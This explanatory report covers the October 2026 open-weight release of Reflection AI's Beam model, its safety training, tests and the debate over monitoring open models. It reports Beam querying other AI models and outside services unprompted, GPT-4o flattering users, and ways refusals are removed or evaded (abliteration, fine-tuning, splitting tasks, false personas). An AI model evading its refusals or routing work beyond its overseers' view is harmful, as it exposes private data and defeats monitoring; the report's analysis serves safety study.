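# Safety testing and oversight of Reflection AI's open-weight model Beam

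## What Beam is and how it was released

Beam is a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to read and write text. It is the first model from Reflection AI, a start-up in New York. Reflection announced Beam on 5 October 2026 and on 16 October released the model itself for anyone to download. Beam handles only text. Reflection built it for writing software and for agent work, in which a model takes a series of actions by itself, such as looking something up, running a program and fixing the program when it fails.

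Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded Reflection AI in March 2024 (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). Laskin is chief executive, and Antonoglou is president and chief technology officer. Its best-known backer is the chipmaker Nvidia. According to the news digest Particle News, Nvidia put about $800 million into a 2025 funding round that valued Reflection at $8 billion. The valuation has since reached $25 billion. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in talks to invest more or to buy the company, according to a timeline by the forecasting firm FutureSearch.

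Chinese companies make most of the strongest models that anyone can download, and Reflection is selling an American alternative. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes the intended customers as Western companies and governments that will not or cannot use Chinese models. Forlini reports that in May 2026, months before Beam became public, Reflection agreed to supply its models to the US Department of Energy and the Department of War.

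### The model

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which are set by training and determine what the model produces. For example, a simple spam filter might add 2.1 to an email's score for the word "prize" and subtract 0.8 for the word "meeting". Those numbers are the filter's weights, and anyone who can edit them can make it stop treating "prize" as a sign of spam. Beam has 501.3 billion weights, according to EconoTimes' *Reflection AI Makes Beam Weights Available for Download to Developers* (2026). Press accounts usually call them parameters, which means the same thing here.

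Beam is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which means that its network contains many separate blocks of weights. For each token (a word or a piece of a word), a small routing component picks a few blocks to use. Each token uses about 23.4 billion weights, a little under 5 per cent of the total. Beam therefore needs little computation for its size, because the amount of arithmetic depends on the number of active weights rather than the total.

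A machine running Beam at full speed has to keep all the weights in memory, because any of the idle blocks may be needed for the next token. At 16 bits each, the 501 billion weights take up about a terabyte. Reflection also published smaller, quantised versions, which store each weight less precisely and so need less hardware but lose some quality (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*). At 4 bits each, the weights would take up roughly 250 gigabytes. That is too much for an ordinary laptop, but a small company could easily afford the hardware.

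Reflection trained Beam in stages. The first took just under four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips and used 23.8 trillion tokens from the public web and commercial sources, including a good deal of software code, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Reflection AI debuts open-source Beam model with 501B parameters*. A middle stage improved Beam's reasoning and extended the text it can take in at once to a million tokens. Reflection then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for the attempts that succeed. That stage used 10,500 chips and produced more than 100 million attempts, according to Constantin (2026) in *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2*.

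Reflection says Beam learned some things at this stage that the company hadn't planned. According to its announcement, Beam got better at browsing the web although the practice tasks included no browsing, and once it had web access, it learned without instruction to question other AI models. The claim about browsing seems to conflict with Deutscher's report, which lists web search among the skills that the practice environments targeted. Every one of these stages adjusted the same set of weights, as does any further training that an outsider does on a downloaded copy.

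### Open weights, fine-tuning and testing

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. According to an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August, people can then inspect the model, modify it and run it on their own infrastructure. A hospital, for example, could run Beam on a server in its own building and never send patients' notes outside. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service that its developer or an approved partner runs, and they cannot download its weights. Claude and ChatGPT work this way.

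"Open-weight" describes Beam more accurately than "open source", a term many news reports use but which suggests more than Reflection has promised. A model can have open weights while its training data and code stay secret. Particle News reported that in 2025 Reflection planned to keep its datasets and full training pipeline private.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. Deutscher gives the example of a coding start-up that trains Beam on more programming work to make it better at programming. Fine-tuning can strengthen or remove a behaviour, including one that the developer added for safety.

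Developers add such behaviour as a safeguard, a measure meant to prevent misuse. A safeguard can be part of the model, as when the model is trained to refuse a request for a nerve-agent recipe, or separate from it, as when a filter blocks that request before it reaches the model. The difference matters for Beam because a download includes the model but not the filter.

Red-teaming and safety evaluations both test whether a model's safeguards work. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make the model behave harmfully so that they find faults before release. A tester might pose as a novelist who needs a working recipe for something dangerous, then as a safety inspector if that fails. Red-teaming depends on the testers' ingenuity and can reveal faults that nobody thought to list. A safety evaluation is a repeatable test that yields a score. For example, a laboratory could give every version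 of a model the same 500 dangerous requests and count the answers that would help an attacker. An evaluation measures only what its designers include, but it allows a comparison between Beam as Reflection released it and Beam after someone has fine-tuned it.

### Three ways to use Beam

Where the weights run decides who is in a position to filter or record what people ask.

Reflection also offers Beam as a service running on machines it controls. On the day the weights were released, the service was in free public beta and Reflection was still working out a price, according to Marshall (2026) in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. Like the developer of a closed model, Reflection can log requests to this service, place filters around the model, block customers who abuse it, and quickly replace the model with a corrected version.

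A customer can instead go to a hosting provider, a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines and sells access to it. Baseten is one of Reflection's hosting partners, and Marshall notes that such partners set their own prices. For the customer, this is much like using a closed model, but the provider, not Reflection, decides whether there is a filter and what it blocks, so filtering may differ between providers running the same weights.

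The remaining way to use Beam is to download the weights and run them on your own hardware or on rented machines you control. Reflection AI's website advertises this option to companies that want to customise a model without depending on a vendor, and to public bodies that want full control over a model's security and governance. No outside company has to see the requests. Users can add stricter safeguards than Reflection's, or fine-tune the model to remove the ones it came with.

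### From the scoop to the download

News of Beam's launch became public on Sunday 4 October, when the news site Axios reported that it was close. Olson (2026), in *A powerful new model from startup Reflection is set to shake up the AI race*, wrote that the model would at first lag behind the best American systems and compete with the top Chinese open-weight ones. According to Olson's sources, Reflection had spent the preceding weeks describing its plans to interested parties in Washington and elsewhere. A spokesperson declined to comment.

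Reflection announced Beam the next day. On 5 October it opened a waitlist, through which a select group could try an early version on Reflection's own platform. Constantin reported that final red-teaming and evaluations were still under way. The company promised to release the weights later that month, along with a technical report, material for developers and a model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. Until those appeared, outsiders had little to check. A summary on the Korean PyTorch user forum, *Reflection AI, 활성 23B로 추론 연산을 줄인 501B 오픈 웨이트 모델 Beam* (2026), pointed out that the only evidence available was the tables and figures in Reflection's own post.

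Reflection released the weights with more than 40 partners on Friday 16 October, eleven days after the announcement. It put them on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, under the Apache 2.0 licence. According to Deutscher, the release included "training recipes" (code templates for fine-tuning Beam) and ready-made settings for several popular programs that run language models. It also included a small companion model that drafts text for Beam to check, which lowers the hardware cost of each answer.

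Reflection also supplied tools that measure how customising Beam changes its abilities and guardrails. A company that fine-tunes Beam for customer service can use them to check whether it has accidentally damaged the model's refusals. The tools don't stop anyone from removing the refusals deliberately, and someone who does so could use the same measurements to confirm that it worked.

### What the licence allows

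Apache 2.0 is a standard licence that programmers have used for two decades to share software. It lets anyone use, copy, alter and redistribute the work, and sell products built on it, without paying or asking permission. Anyone who passes the work on must include the licence text, keep the existing copyright notices and mark any files they changed. The licence also grants the patent rights needed to use the work and disclaims any warranty.

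The licence has no list of forbidden uses and does not require anyone to keep safeguards in place. Someone who fine-tunes Beam to remove its refusals and publishes the result does not break the licence, as long as they meet its paperwork requirements. Criminal law still applies to what people do with the modified model.

Other developers have released open-weight models on different terms. Meta published a larger one, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October, one day before Reflection AI released Beam's weights. Marshall reports that Meta's licence requires products built on the model to display its name, and requires any company with more than $20 million in revenue to get a separate agreement before selling access to the model as a service. These terms are more commercial than safety-related, but they give Meta some say over who becomes a large hosting provider. OpenAI released two open-weight models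 in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, along with a usage policy, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

Reflection cannot take the weights back. The copyright permission in Apache 2.0 is perpetual and irrevocable, so the company could release a later Beam on stricter terms but could not withdraw the current terms from people who already have this one. The bigger obstacle is that downloaded copies will keep working even if Reflection deletes its files from Hugging Face. If a tester finds a serious fault in Beam, Reflection can correct its own service, warn its partners and publish a better version, but nobody has to install it. The developer of a closed model could fix or withdraw the model for all its users at once. Only tests that Reflection finished before 16 October could change what the public received or stop the release.

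### The dispute

People who agree on these facts still disagree about whether releasing a model this way is safe, and they did so before Beam. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). After GPT-2, it released no open-weight language model until August 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Critics say open models are harder to monitor and regulate than closed ones, while supporters say openness has security advantages. Olson described both views just before Beam's announcement. In Beam's case, people disagree about three questions: whether safety training lasts once anyone can train the public weights further, how much risk Beam adds to what people could already do with existing models and other tools, and which laws and official tests apply to a model that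 its developer no longer controls.

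## What Reflection said and published about safety testing

According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests*, Beam was still in final red-teaming and evaluation when Reflection announced it on 5 October. The company planned to finish testing before releasing the weights, and promised to publish its safety results in a technical report alongside them. It also promised to open-source the safety tests it had built for its own use.

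Together, the two promises make Reflection's safety claims easier to check. If Reflection reported that Beam refused 98 per cent of requests for malware, anyone with the test and the weights could send Beam the same requests and compare the results. This is harder with a closed model, because its developer can change the model or its filters between tests.

Reflection had planned for a check before release since at least January 2026. Reflection AI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), an advertisement for a safety lead, put one person in charge of red-teaming and turning the findings into safeguards. In a fuller copy of the text, this person was also expected to confirm that every release met the company's risk thresholds, as a "critical gatekeeper" for its open-weight models. The advertisement doesn't give the thresholds or show whether anyone held the post when Beam came out, or had the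 power to stop the release.

On 5 October outsiders could compare Beam's coding ability with its rivals', but Reflection left the equivalent safety figures until later. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, Beam scored 80.1 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 81.0. Pogorelec notes that the rivals' scores came from two outside firms, Artificial Analysis and DataCurve.

### How Reflection trained Beam for safety

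Reflection trained a separate model for safety and then combined it with the main one. Both began from the same checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, probably just before the four weeks of reinforcement learning, though Pogorelec doesn't specify. Reflection trained one copy further on tasks such as fixing software and made the other into what it calls a safety and alignment model. "Alignment" is the broader aim of getting a model to act as its developers intend.

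Reflection AI's *Member of Technical Staff*, an undated job advertisement that the company reworded after Beam's release, describes some of its training methods. Reflection uses supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers. Its examples include reasoning that takes the company's written policies into account. It also uses reinforcement learning, with a second model grading each answer in context. The same answer about lethal doses might then get a different grade if the person asking is a nurse than if they have just threatened a relative. The advertisement describes Reflection's methods in general, so Beam's safety model may not have had all of this training.

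Reflection then used distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the outputs of others. At each point in an answer, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. If a user asks for a fraudulent email, the safety model might give a 98 per cent probability to a token that begins a refusal. Distillation adjusts the combined model's weights until its probabilities are similar to the safety model's. For a request to fix a bug, the combined model learns to imitate the main model. If this works, a single set of weights can code like the main model and refuse harmful requests like the safety model.

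Pogorelec doesn't report why Reflection chose this method, but one common reason to separate the two kinds of training is that they conflict. Microsoft AI (2026) describes the same problem with its model MAI-Thinking-1, since safety requires a model to refuse some requests and helpfulness requires it to comply. A coding run that rewards only finished tasks gives no reward for refusing, so a long run may make the model less likely to refuse. Microsoft included both aims in the same reinforcement learning. A developer who does that has to decide how much to reward a correct refusal compared with a fixed bug. If the reward for refusing is too high, the model starts turning down harmless work.

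Giving the safety team its own copy is also practical, because the team doesn't have to wait for the main run or interrupt it. If testers later find a gap, the team can retrain the safety model and repeat the distillation without repeating the main run.

Some of the safety training may be lost in distillation. The combined model learns to imitate its teachers on the requests used for distillation, and it may behave differently on others. If the safety examples were mostly short chats, the combined model might refuse a direct request to write a password stealer but write one forty steps into a coding job, where it learned to imitate the main model. Reflection built Beam for long agent tasks, so such a gap would matter more than it would in a simple chatbot.

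Distillation can also weaken safety without much effect on the usual measure of success, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which training typically reduces. It measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. If the safety model begins a harmful answer to some request 2 per cent of the time and the combined model does so 10 per cent of the time, harmful answers are five times as common, but the divergence is only about 0.05. It would be about the same if the teacher split its choice evenly between two harmless synonyms and the student chose one of them 66 per cent of the time. A low average divergence is therefore weak evidence that the refusals survived. Good scores for the safety model alone would not be enough to show this either, because the public received the combined model.

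### The tests Reflection describes

In the newer advertisement, Reflection AI says it has published an Open Safety Framework and a Beam Safety Technical Report. The framework is the basis on which Reflection decides how risky a model is, and the company's tests for dangerous abilities feed into that decision and into whether to launch. The advertisement also describes several kinds of test:

| Test | What it covers | How it works |
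|---|---|---|
| Iris Safety Evaluations | More than 15 kinds of harm, including self-harm, cyberattacks, child safety, fraud and privacy | Single questions, longer conversations and agent tasks |
| Systemic risk evaluations | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear, and cyber risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control | Tests of ability, based on specific ways that harm could come about |
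| Red-teaming | Misuse, tricks that get round refusals, hidden instructions in text the model reads, and failures of alignment | Human testers and automated attackers that adapt to the model |
| Human uplift studies | How much the model helps people do something | Trials with people, including some in biology laboratories |
| Live trials | How Beam behaves in ordinary use | Beam runs a real business, in a partnership with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents in this way |

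The advertisement gives no scores or comparison models. It describes most of this work as duties for the person Reflection hires, so it's unclear how much of it Reflection did on Beam before 16 October. The exception is the live trial, which Reflection describes as under way, but the advertisement doesn't give its start date or results. The person hired would also work with outside evaluators and government institutes on tests before release, but this doesn't show whether any of them tested Beam.

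The Iris tests measure how Beam behaves, such as whether it refuses to help someone commit fraud, while the systemic risk evaluations measure what it is able to do, such as whether it knows enough to help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Ability is especially important for an open-weight model because a user may remove the refusals and keep the knowledge.

Refusals can also distort a test of ability. A model that declines all dangerous biology questions scores zero whether or not it could answer them. To find out what a determined user could get from Beam, testers would first have to remove or get round its refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, similarly argue that altered versions of an open model need testing too, because users can alter the model and switch off outside safeguards.

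The advertisement shows that Reflection plans to check that safety holds in quantised versions and when a customer adds web search or standing instructions. It doesn't mention testing fine-tuned versions for dangerous abilities. It does list resistance to fine-tuning attacks as a research subject, along with resistance to "abliteration" (editing the weights to remove a model's tendency to refuse), so Reflection evidently regards both problems as unsolved.

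The company also tracks over-refusal, the rate at which a model refuses harmless requests. A developer needs this figure alongside the refusal rate for dangerous requests, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on a test containing only dangerous requests.

Other companies have disclosed the kind of detail that would let outsiders judge Beam. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of how AI companies test their models, lists four named biology and chemistry benchmarks for one developer. They include WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and VCT, which tests whether a model can solve problems that come up in virology experiments. A reader who knows the benchmark and the score can compare the model with others tested on it.

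Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) also connects the test results to the release decision. Before releasing Code World Model, a model for writing and reasoning about software, Meta tested it in the areas that the company's framework lists as potentially catastrophic, and checked whether it tended to act against its developers' intentions. Meta concluded that the model added no frontier risks beyond those already present in the AI ecosystem, and released the weights for that reason. The counterpart for Beam would be Reflection's risk decision under the Open Safety Framework. The advertisement mentions such decisions but not the one for Beam.

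### What became of the two promises

Reflection says it has published a safety report on Beam, so it appears to have kept at least part of its first promise. It is unclear whether the report came out with the weights, as promised. Deutscher mentioned neither a technical report nor any safety score when describing what Reflection released on 16 October. This is weak evidence that Reflection was late, because Deutscher was writing mainly about tools for developers and could easily have left such a report out.

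The press coverage and the advertisement do not establish Beam's scores, the models Reflection compared it with, or the role of outside testers either. The technical report may contain all of these, and so may the model card that Reflection promised to release with the weights. These omissions are no reason to think that Reflection skipped a test.

The second promise, to open-source the internal tests, is harder to judge because the tools that Reflection released for measuring the effects of customisation could include all, some or none of the Iris tests. If Reflection has released the complete tests, outsiders can repeat its measurements on the original Beam. If it has released only a smaller set for customers, those customers can check their own versions but can't confirm Reflection's scores.

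Customers can compare Beam before and after fine-tuning more reliably if they use more test requests. Suppose a bank fine-tunes Beam on transcripts of customer calls, and its refusal rate for fraud requests falls from 97 per cent to 93 per cent. A difference of that size could easily be chance in a test of 100 requests, but almost certainly not in a test of 2,000. The comparison also covers only the harms and languages in the test, so if every request is in English, the bank learns little about how its version behaves in Spanish.

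Deutscher reported that Reflection would publish recipes for self-distillation, in which Beam learns from its own outputs, after the release. The company presents this as a way to improve quality, but it also changes the weights, so a user would have reason to run the same comparison afterwards.

Once the requests in a safety test are public, a developer can train a model to refuse those requests and get a high score without making it safer in general. To prevent this, laboratories often publish part of a test and keep the rest secret. Reflection could do the same with the Iris tests, though outsiders would then have to trust Reflection about the secret part.

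### Safeguards outside the model

Reflection also wants to give other companies filters to use with its models. One of the duties in the advertisement is to build classifiers, small programs that detect harmful requests and answers. Some would be linear probes, which check for signs of harmful content in the numbers a model computes while it works, and take very little computing power to run. Reflection wants to ship the classifiers with guidance for hosting providers and open-source developers. Deutscher's list of what came out on 16 October doesn't include any classifiers.

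Reflection asks for classifiers that catch nearly all harmful cases and stay "reasonably precise", which is difficult because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It flags 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so a hosting provider that blocked every flagged request would block about 100 harmless requests for each harmful one. Someone who runs the weights privately can also leave the classifier out.

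Reflection can require safeguards on its own services. The advertisement describes monitoring on those services as requests arrive and afterwards. It also describes "trusted access" programmes, which would give vetted security teams defensive tools and, over time, more capable models.

The first of these tools is Laser, which uses AI agents for penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems to find weaknesses. Dynamic Business' *Reflection AI launches autonomous penetration testing tool* reported on 25 November that only verified organisations may use Laser, and only for defence. Reflection is evidently willing to restrict a tool when it sees a risk of misuse. The vetting keeps a real capability from attackers if most of Laser's ability comes from software that Reflection keeps private, but if most of it comes from Beam, a skilled attacker could build something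 similar from the public weights.

### Beam's use of other AI models

Reflection reported that Beam, when given web access, searched for other language models itself and questioned them. It also used online services that extract text from images to read documents, which is a sensible workaround because Beam can't process images. It may have questioned other models for a similar reason. A model can learn to look for outside help if training rewards finished tasks and doesn't penalise such help.

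The behaviour is useful, and Reflection reported it in the announcement advertising Beam. But it affects safety in a few ways, starting with privacy. If a hospital runs Beam on its own server to protect patients' notes, but Beam has web access and sends a scanned letter to an outside service, patient information still leaves the hospital. Pogorelec recommends logging what Beam does before giving it network access. A cautious user could go further and restrict it to a short list of approved sites.

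Another model might also answer a question that Beam would refuse, and Beam could pass the answer on. Or the reply might contain instructions that someone else planted, and Beam might follow them. The red-teaming in Reflection's advertisement covers attacks that use planted instructions, but it isn't clear whether the company tested what happens when Beam consults another model.

Web access also makes Beam's test results harder to interpret. A test of biological knowledge without web access measures what is in Beam's weights, but adding access means the score also depends on what Beam can reach, and it could later rise because another company has released a better model. A full account of Beam's safety would include scores with and without web access and list the services available during testing.

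### The eleven days before release

Reflection may have spent more or less time on testing than the eleven days between announcement and release. "Final" red-teaming implies earlier rounds. The work could also have ended well before 16 October, with the remaining time spent preparing the files and waiting for partners.

Some kinds of testing fit easily into eleven days. An automated test with 500 requests in each of 15 categories needs 7,500 answers, which a company with thousands of chips could produce in hours. Over the eleven days, human testers could try many approaches, and Reflection could fix a small fault and test again. A human uplift study is slower, because researchers have to recruit people and compare how well they do a task with and without the model. Any large uplift study that informed the release probably began before the announcement, perhaps on an earlier version of Beam.

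More testing time would not have ruled out every fault. If Beam gave no harmful answer to 500 test requests, its true failure rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That may be acceptable on a service where the provider blocks people who keep trying, but nobody monitors attempts on a private copy. At a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, someone who tried 500 times would have about a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer, assuming independent tries.

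It also matters which version Reflection tested. Red-teaming is supposed to lead to changes, and results from before a change are for a version that nobody will receive. The Future of Life Institute therefore records whether companies ran their final safety tests on the version they released. It is not established whether Reflection did so for Beam. That is harder for Reflection than for many developers because it released several quantised versions along with the standard one, and each can behave slightly differently.

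The announcement probably put some pressure on the testers, because a delay would have been embarrassing once Reflection had told the public to expect the weights in October and more than 40 partners were preparing for them. But Reflection had named only the month, so it could have tested for another fifteen days and still released the weights in October. It may have released Beam on the 16th because the tests were finished and had found nothing serious, or it may have accepted some faults. A dated record of what the final round found, and of what Reflection changed as a result, would show which.

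## The case that open models are harder to monitor and regulate

In the Axios article of 4 October, Olson wrote that open models "can be harder to monitor and regulate" than those of the three leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He stated this in his own voice, in one sentence, without giving reasons or naming a critic. He also gave one sentence to supporters, who see security advantages in the wide availability and transparency of open models.

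The article, published a day before Reflection announced Beam, reported no fault in the model. Reflection declined to comment, so the article doesn't show how the company would answer this point.

Researchers argue that a developer that publishes a model's weights can't see how people use the model, suspend someone who misuses it, or correct or withdraw the copies. They also say that other people can alter the model, and that responsibility for any harm is spread among the developer, the person who altered the model, the hosting provider and the user. Some of these claims apply to Beam more than others.

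### Seeing and suspending users

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept that after release a developer can't monitor where people run the model, detect patterns of abuse or trace a case of misuse to its source. They wrote the paper for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, which publishes model weights itself and makes Beam's rival GLM-5.2. Z.AI has a commercial interest in playing down these problems, which makes the admission more convincing.

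Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that once someone downloads a model, the developer can no longer investigate abuse of that copy, shut it down, or use any other control that a company has over a model it runs itself.

Investigators can also learn little from the text that a private copy produces. A company that runs a model can add a hidden mark to its output, for example by favouring certain words in a pattern that software can detect. According to Tse and colleagues, people who run their own copy can leave the mark out or retrain the model to remove it. Casper and colleagues describe methods that use a model's weights to identify the earlier model it came from. Those methods could identify an altered Beam that someone had published, but they require the weights, which an investigator with only a fraudulent email would not have.

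Monitoring can catch misuse that a model's refusals miss. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic (2025) described how attackers it linked to the Chinese state used Claude's coding tool against about thirty organisations. They got past Claude's refusals by splitting the work into harmless-looking steps and claiming to work for a security firm. Anthropic noticed the activity, spent ten days mapping the operation, closed the accounts it found and warned affected organisations. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including some that ran scams.

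These reports show that monitoring catches some serious misuse, but not how much it misses, because each company can count only the cases it found. The attackers who used Claude had already broken into a few of their targets before Anthropic stopped them.

Closed developers can also decide who gets access. OpenAI offers models for cybersecurity work through Daybreak, and The Next Web reported in August 2026 that users have to prove their identity, accept monitoring, keep to approved uses and sign legal declarations. From 1 September each individual account also needed a hardware security key, a small device that stops someone from logging in with only a stolen password. Reflection could set similar conditions for its own service, but not for copies of Beam that people have already downloaded.

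### A fraudster with three options

Suppose a scammer wants companies to pay their suppliers' invoices into his bank account. He needs emails that seem to come from the suppliers and give new bank details. A well-trained model would probably refuse if he explained this, so he just asks for a polite note telling a customer that "our bank details have changed", which any honest firm might also request. He then asks for similar notes in the names of other suppliers, and by the end of the week he has requested 300.

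On a closed service, the company running the model could notice him because, although no single request looks suspicious, few honest customers write on behalf of 300 unrelated suppliers. The company could suspend his account, look for others that use the same payment card, train its filters to recognise the pattern and give the evidence to the police. If he uses the model through another firm's app, the company may see only the app's account, and the app's maker would have to identify him. He could return under a false name, but the improved filters would apply to him and to anyone else who tried the same method.

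If he uses Beam through Reflection's own hosting service, Reflection could do everything the closed company could. If he uses an independent hosting provider, that provider could notice and suspend him, but Reflection would hear of it only if the provider told it. The provider might not monitor its users, and Beam's licence doesn't require it to.

A suspended user can also take the same requests to another provider. The weights are the same there, so wording that worked before will probably work again unless the new provider has better filters. The user may have several providers to choose from. Marshall reports that four were selling access to Meta's Muse Spark Open on its first day through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models.

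If a user runs Beam on his own computer, nobody else sees his requests or can suspend him. He could also fine-tune the model to stop refusing, then ask openly for what he wants. If he rents the computer, the rental company could close his account, but it would normally know only how much computing he used, not what he asked the model to write.

The people who handle the emails and the money might still notice. An accountant might phone the supplier to check. The email provider might see 300 similar messages from a new account, and the bank might see payments from unrelated firms arriving and leaving within the hour. They can block the messages, freeze the money and call the police.

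All of them could do the same if he used a closed service. A private copy removes the earliest chance to stop him, before he has sent any emails, but leaves the later ones. How much that matters depends on the crime. Banks have long experience with fraud, but someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen might meet far fewer people who could notice.

### Hosting providers as a point of oversight

An open model can still be monitored when a company hosts the copy people are using. Tse and colleagues go further and describe hosting platforms as the place where oversight happens. These platforms include hosting providers such as Baseten, which can check requests and answers, and repositories such as Hugging Face, which can examine the altered versions that people upload but can't see what anyone asks a copy running at home.

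Hosting providers could give Reflection some of the information it lacks by sharing what they find. If one of them suspended the invoice fraudster and described his method to Reflection, Reflection could alert the other providers. Tse and colleagues suggest shared warnings of this kind. They also suggest that developers monitor altered versions that people publish and study abuse of similar closed models, on the assumption that people misuse open models in similar ways. They concede that these measures would leave gaps. Reflection might learn that invoice fraud was common, but not who was committing it with a private copy.

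It is unclear whether Reflection's agreements with its hosting partners require them to monitor use or report abuse. Even if they do, the licence also lets companies host Beam without an agreement.

A repository could check people's identities before letting them download a model. This would do little to limit access to Beam now, because anyone who already has the files may legally put them on a site without such checks. Casper and colleagues note that platforms such as Hugging Face also struggle to find and remove models that break their content policies, because they host so many models. According to Tse and colleagues, restrictions on how people may use a model don't reliably carry over when someone uploads an altered version.

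Companies that run closed models don't see everything either. Some agree not to store certain business customers' requests. A filter can still check each request as it arrives, but staff can't go back a month later and find the invoice fraudster's 300 emails. If the filter judges each request separately and keeps no count, it will probably miss him. A hosting provider that kept logs of Beam's use might catch him when a closed service without logs had not. Detection depends on who runs the model and what records they keep, and the label "open" or "closed" is only a rough guide to that.

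Keeping records also creates privacy risks. The logs that expose a fraudster also hold other customers' medical letters and business plans, which staff could misread or thieves could steal. Tse and colleagues list the ability to process sensitive data on one's own premises as a benefit of open weights. A hospital can keep patients' notes on its own server, where no outsider sees them, but a fraudster gets the same privacy because Reflection can't restrict published weights to legitimate users.

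### How many people can run a private copy

Beam is too big to run on an ordinary laptop, which limits how many people can escape monitoring by running it themselves. Tse and colleagues argue more generally that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes so much computing power and skill that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

But the hardware is becoming easier to get. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) describes how to run Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights to Beam's 501 billion, on desktop computers. Compressed to about 4 bits per weight, the model takes up roughly 493 gigabytes. A Mac Studio, Apple's high-end desktop, has at most 512 gigabytes of memory, which doesn't leave enough room for the model's working data, so Apple split the model between two machines. With four, it produced more than 36 tokens a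 second, well above normal reading speed.

Apple didn't test Beam, but Beam has only about three-fifths as many weights, so a version compressed in the same way should fit on one of these machines. The price would deter someone who is merely curious, but a gang that steals invoice payments could easily afford it, and could also rent larger machines by the hour.

Fine-tuning Beam takes more memory and skill than running it, but one capable group can do it for everyone else. Tse and colleagues distinguish between ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources similar to an AI developer's. They point out that a professional team could remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Those users might not need the hardware to run the altered model, because a careless or dishonest hosting provider could run it for them.

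The cost of hardware keeps many casual users on services that someone could monitor, but it offers much less protection against organised criminals, who are likely to do more damage.

### Correcting and withdrawing copies

OpenAI has released both closed and open-weight models, so comparing them helps show how much the form of release matters. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI couldn't have reversed that release in the same way.

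The fault in GPT-4o mattered even without misuse. Suppose a charity builds a helpline on Beam, and Reflection later discovers that the model responds badly to people in distress. The helpline will keep using the faulty version until someone at the charity hears about the problem and installs a corrected one. If the charity has fine-tuned its copy, it may have to fine-tune and test the corrected model too. Tse and colleagues add that when many products depend on a few open models, a single uncorrected flaw can cause failures in all of them.

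According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, removing a model from the main repositories still significantly hinders many casual malicious users, although existing copies survive. Someone curious about misusing Beam might give up if Hugging Face no longer had it, but a group already planning a crime would probably have saved a copy or know where to find one.

A developer has the most control over a model before it publishes the weights, so it helps to let some people use the model first. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 because of concerns about misuse. Z.AI first let vetted security partners try the model in controlled settings, then gave more people access through its service, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

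Reflection did something similar on a smaller scale when it let people from its waitlist try Beam early. It could watch how they used the model and make changes before the release. A small group over eleven days might reveal a common fault, but it would be less likely to include a determined criminal, who had good reason to wait for the download.

### Altered models and divided responsibility

People can alter some closed models too, through fine-tuning services that developers offer, and researchers have used one such service to remove a model's safeguards. Toh and Jain argue that the developer can detect this and withdraw the altered version, because it runs on the developer's machines. Someone who alters a private copy of Beam decides whether to run Reflection's guardrail checks and whether to share the results. Determining how easily that person could remove Beam's safety training would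 require experiments with altered models.

Alterations also make it harder to say who is responsible for harm. Suppose a small firm fine-tunes Beam to write sales emails, accidentally weakens its refusals and publishes the result. A hosting provider in another country offers this version, and the invoice fraudster uses it. The fraudster is guilty, but the police may never find him. Reflection can point out that it released a safer model, along with tools that would have revealed the damage. The firm had no contact with the fraudster, and the provider didn't alter the model.

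Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model for harmful purposes. Toh and Jain expect accountability to weaken each time someone alters a model and uploads it again. Closed models can also involve several companies, such as when a start-up builds an app on Claude. But Anthropic still runs the model and has a contract with the start-up, so it can cut the app off.

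A developer's licence may not stop people from misusing an open-weight model. *Beyond the Binary*, published in February 2026, cites allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes even though Meta's licence prohibited it. A licence helps only if the developer can discover the breach, identify the culprit and take them to court. Beam's licence doesn't give Reflection grounds to sue over most misuse.

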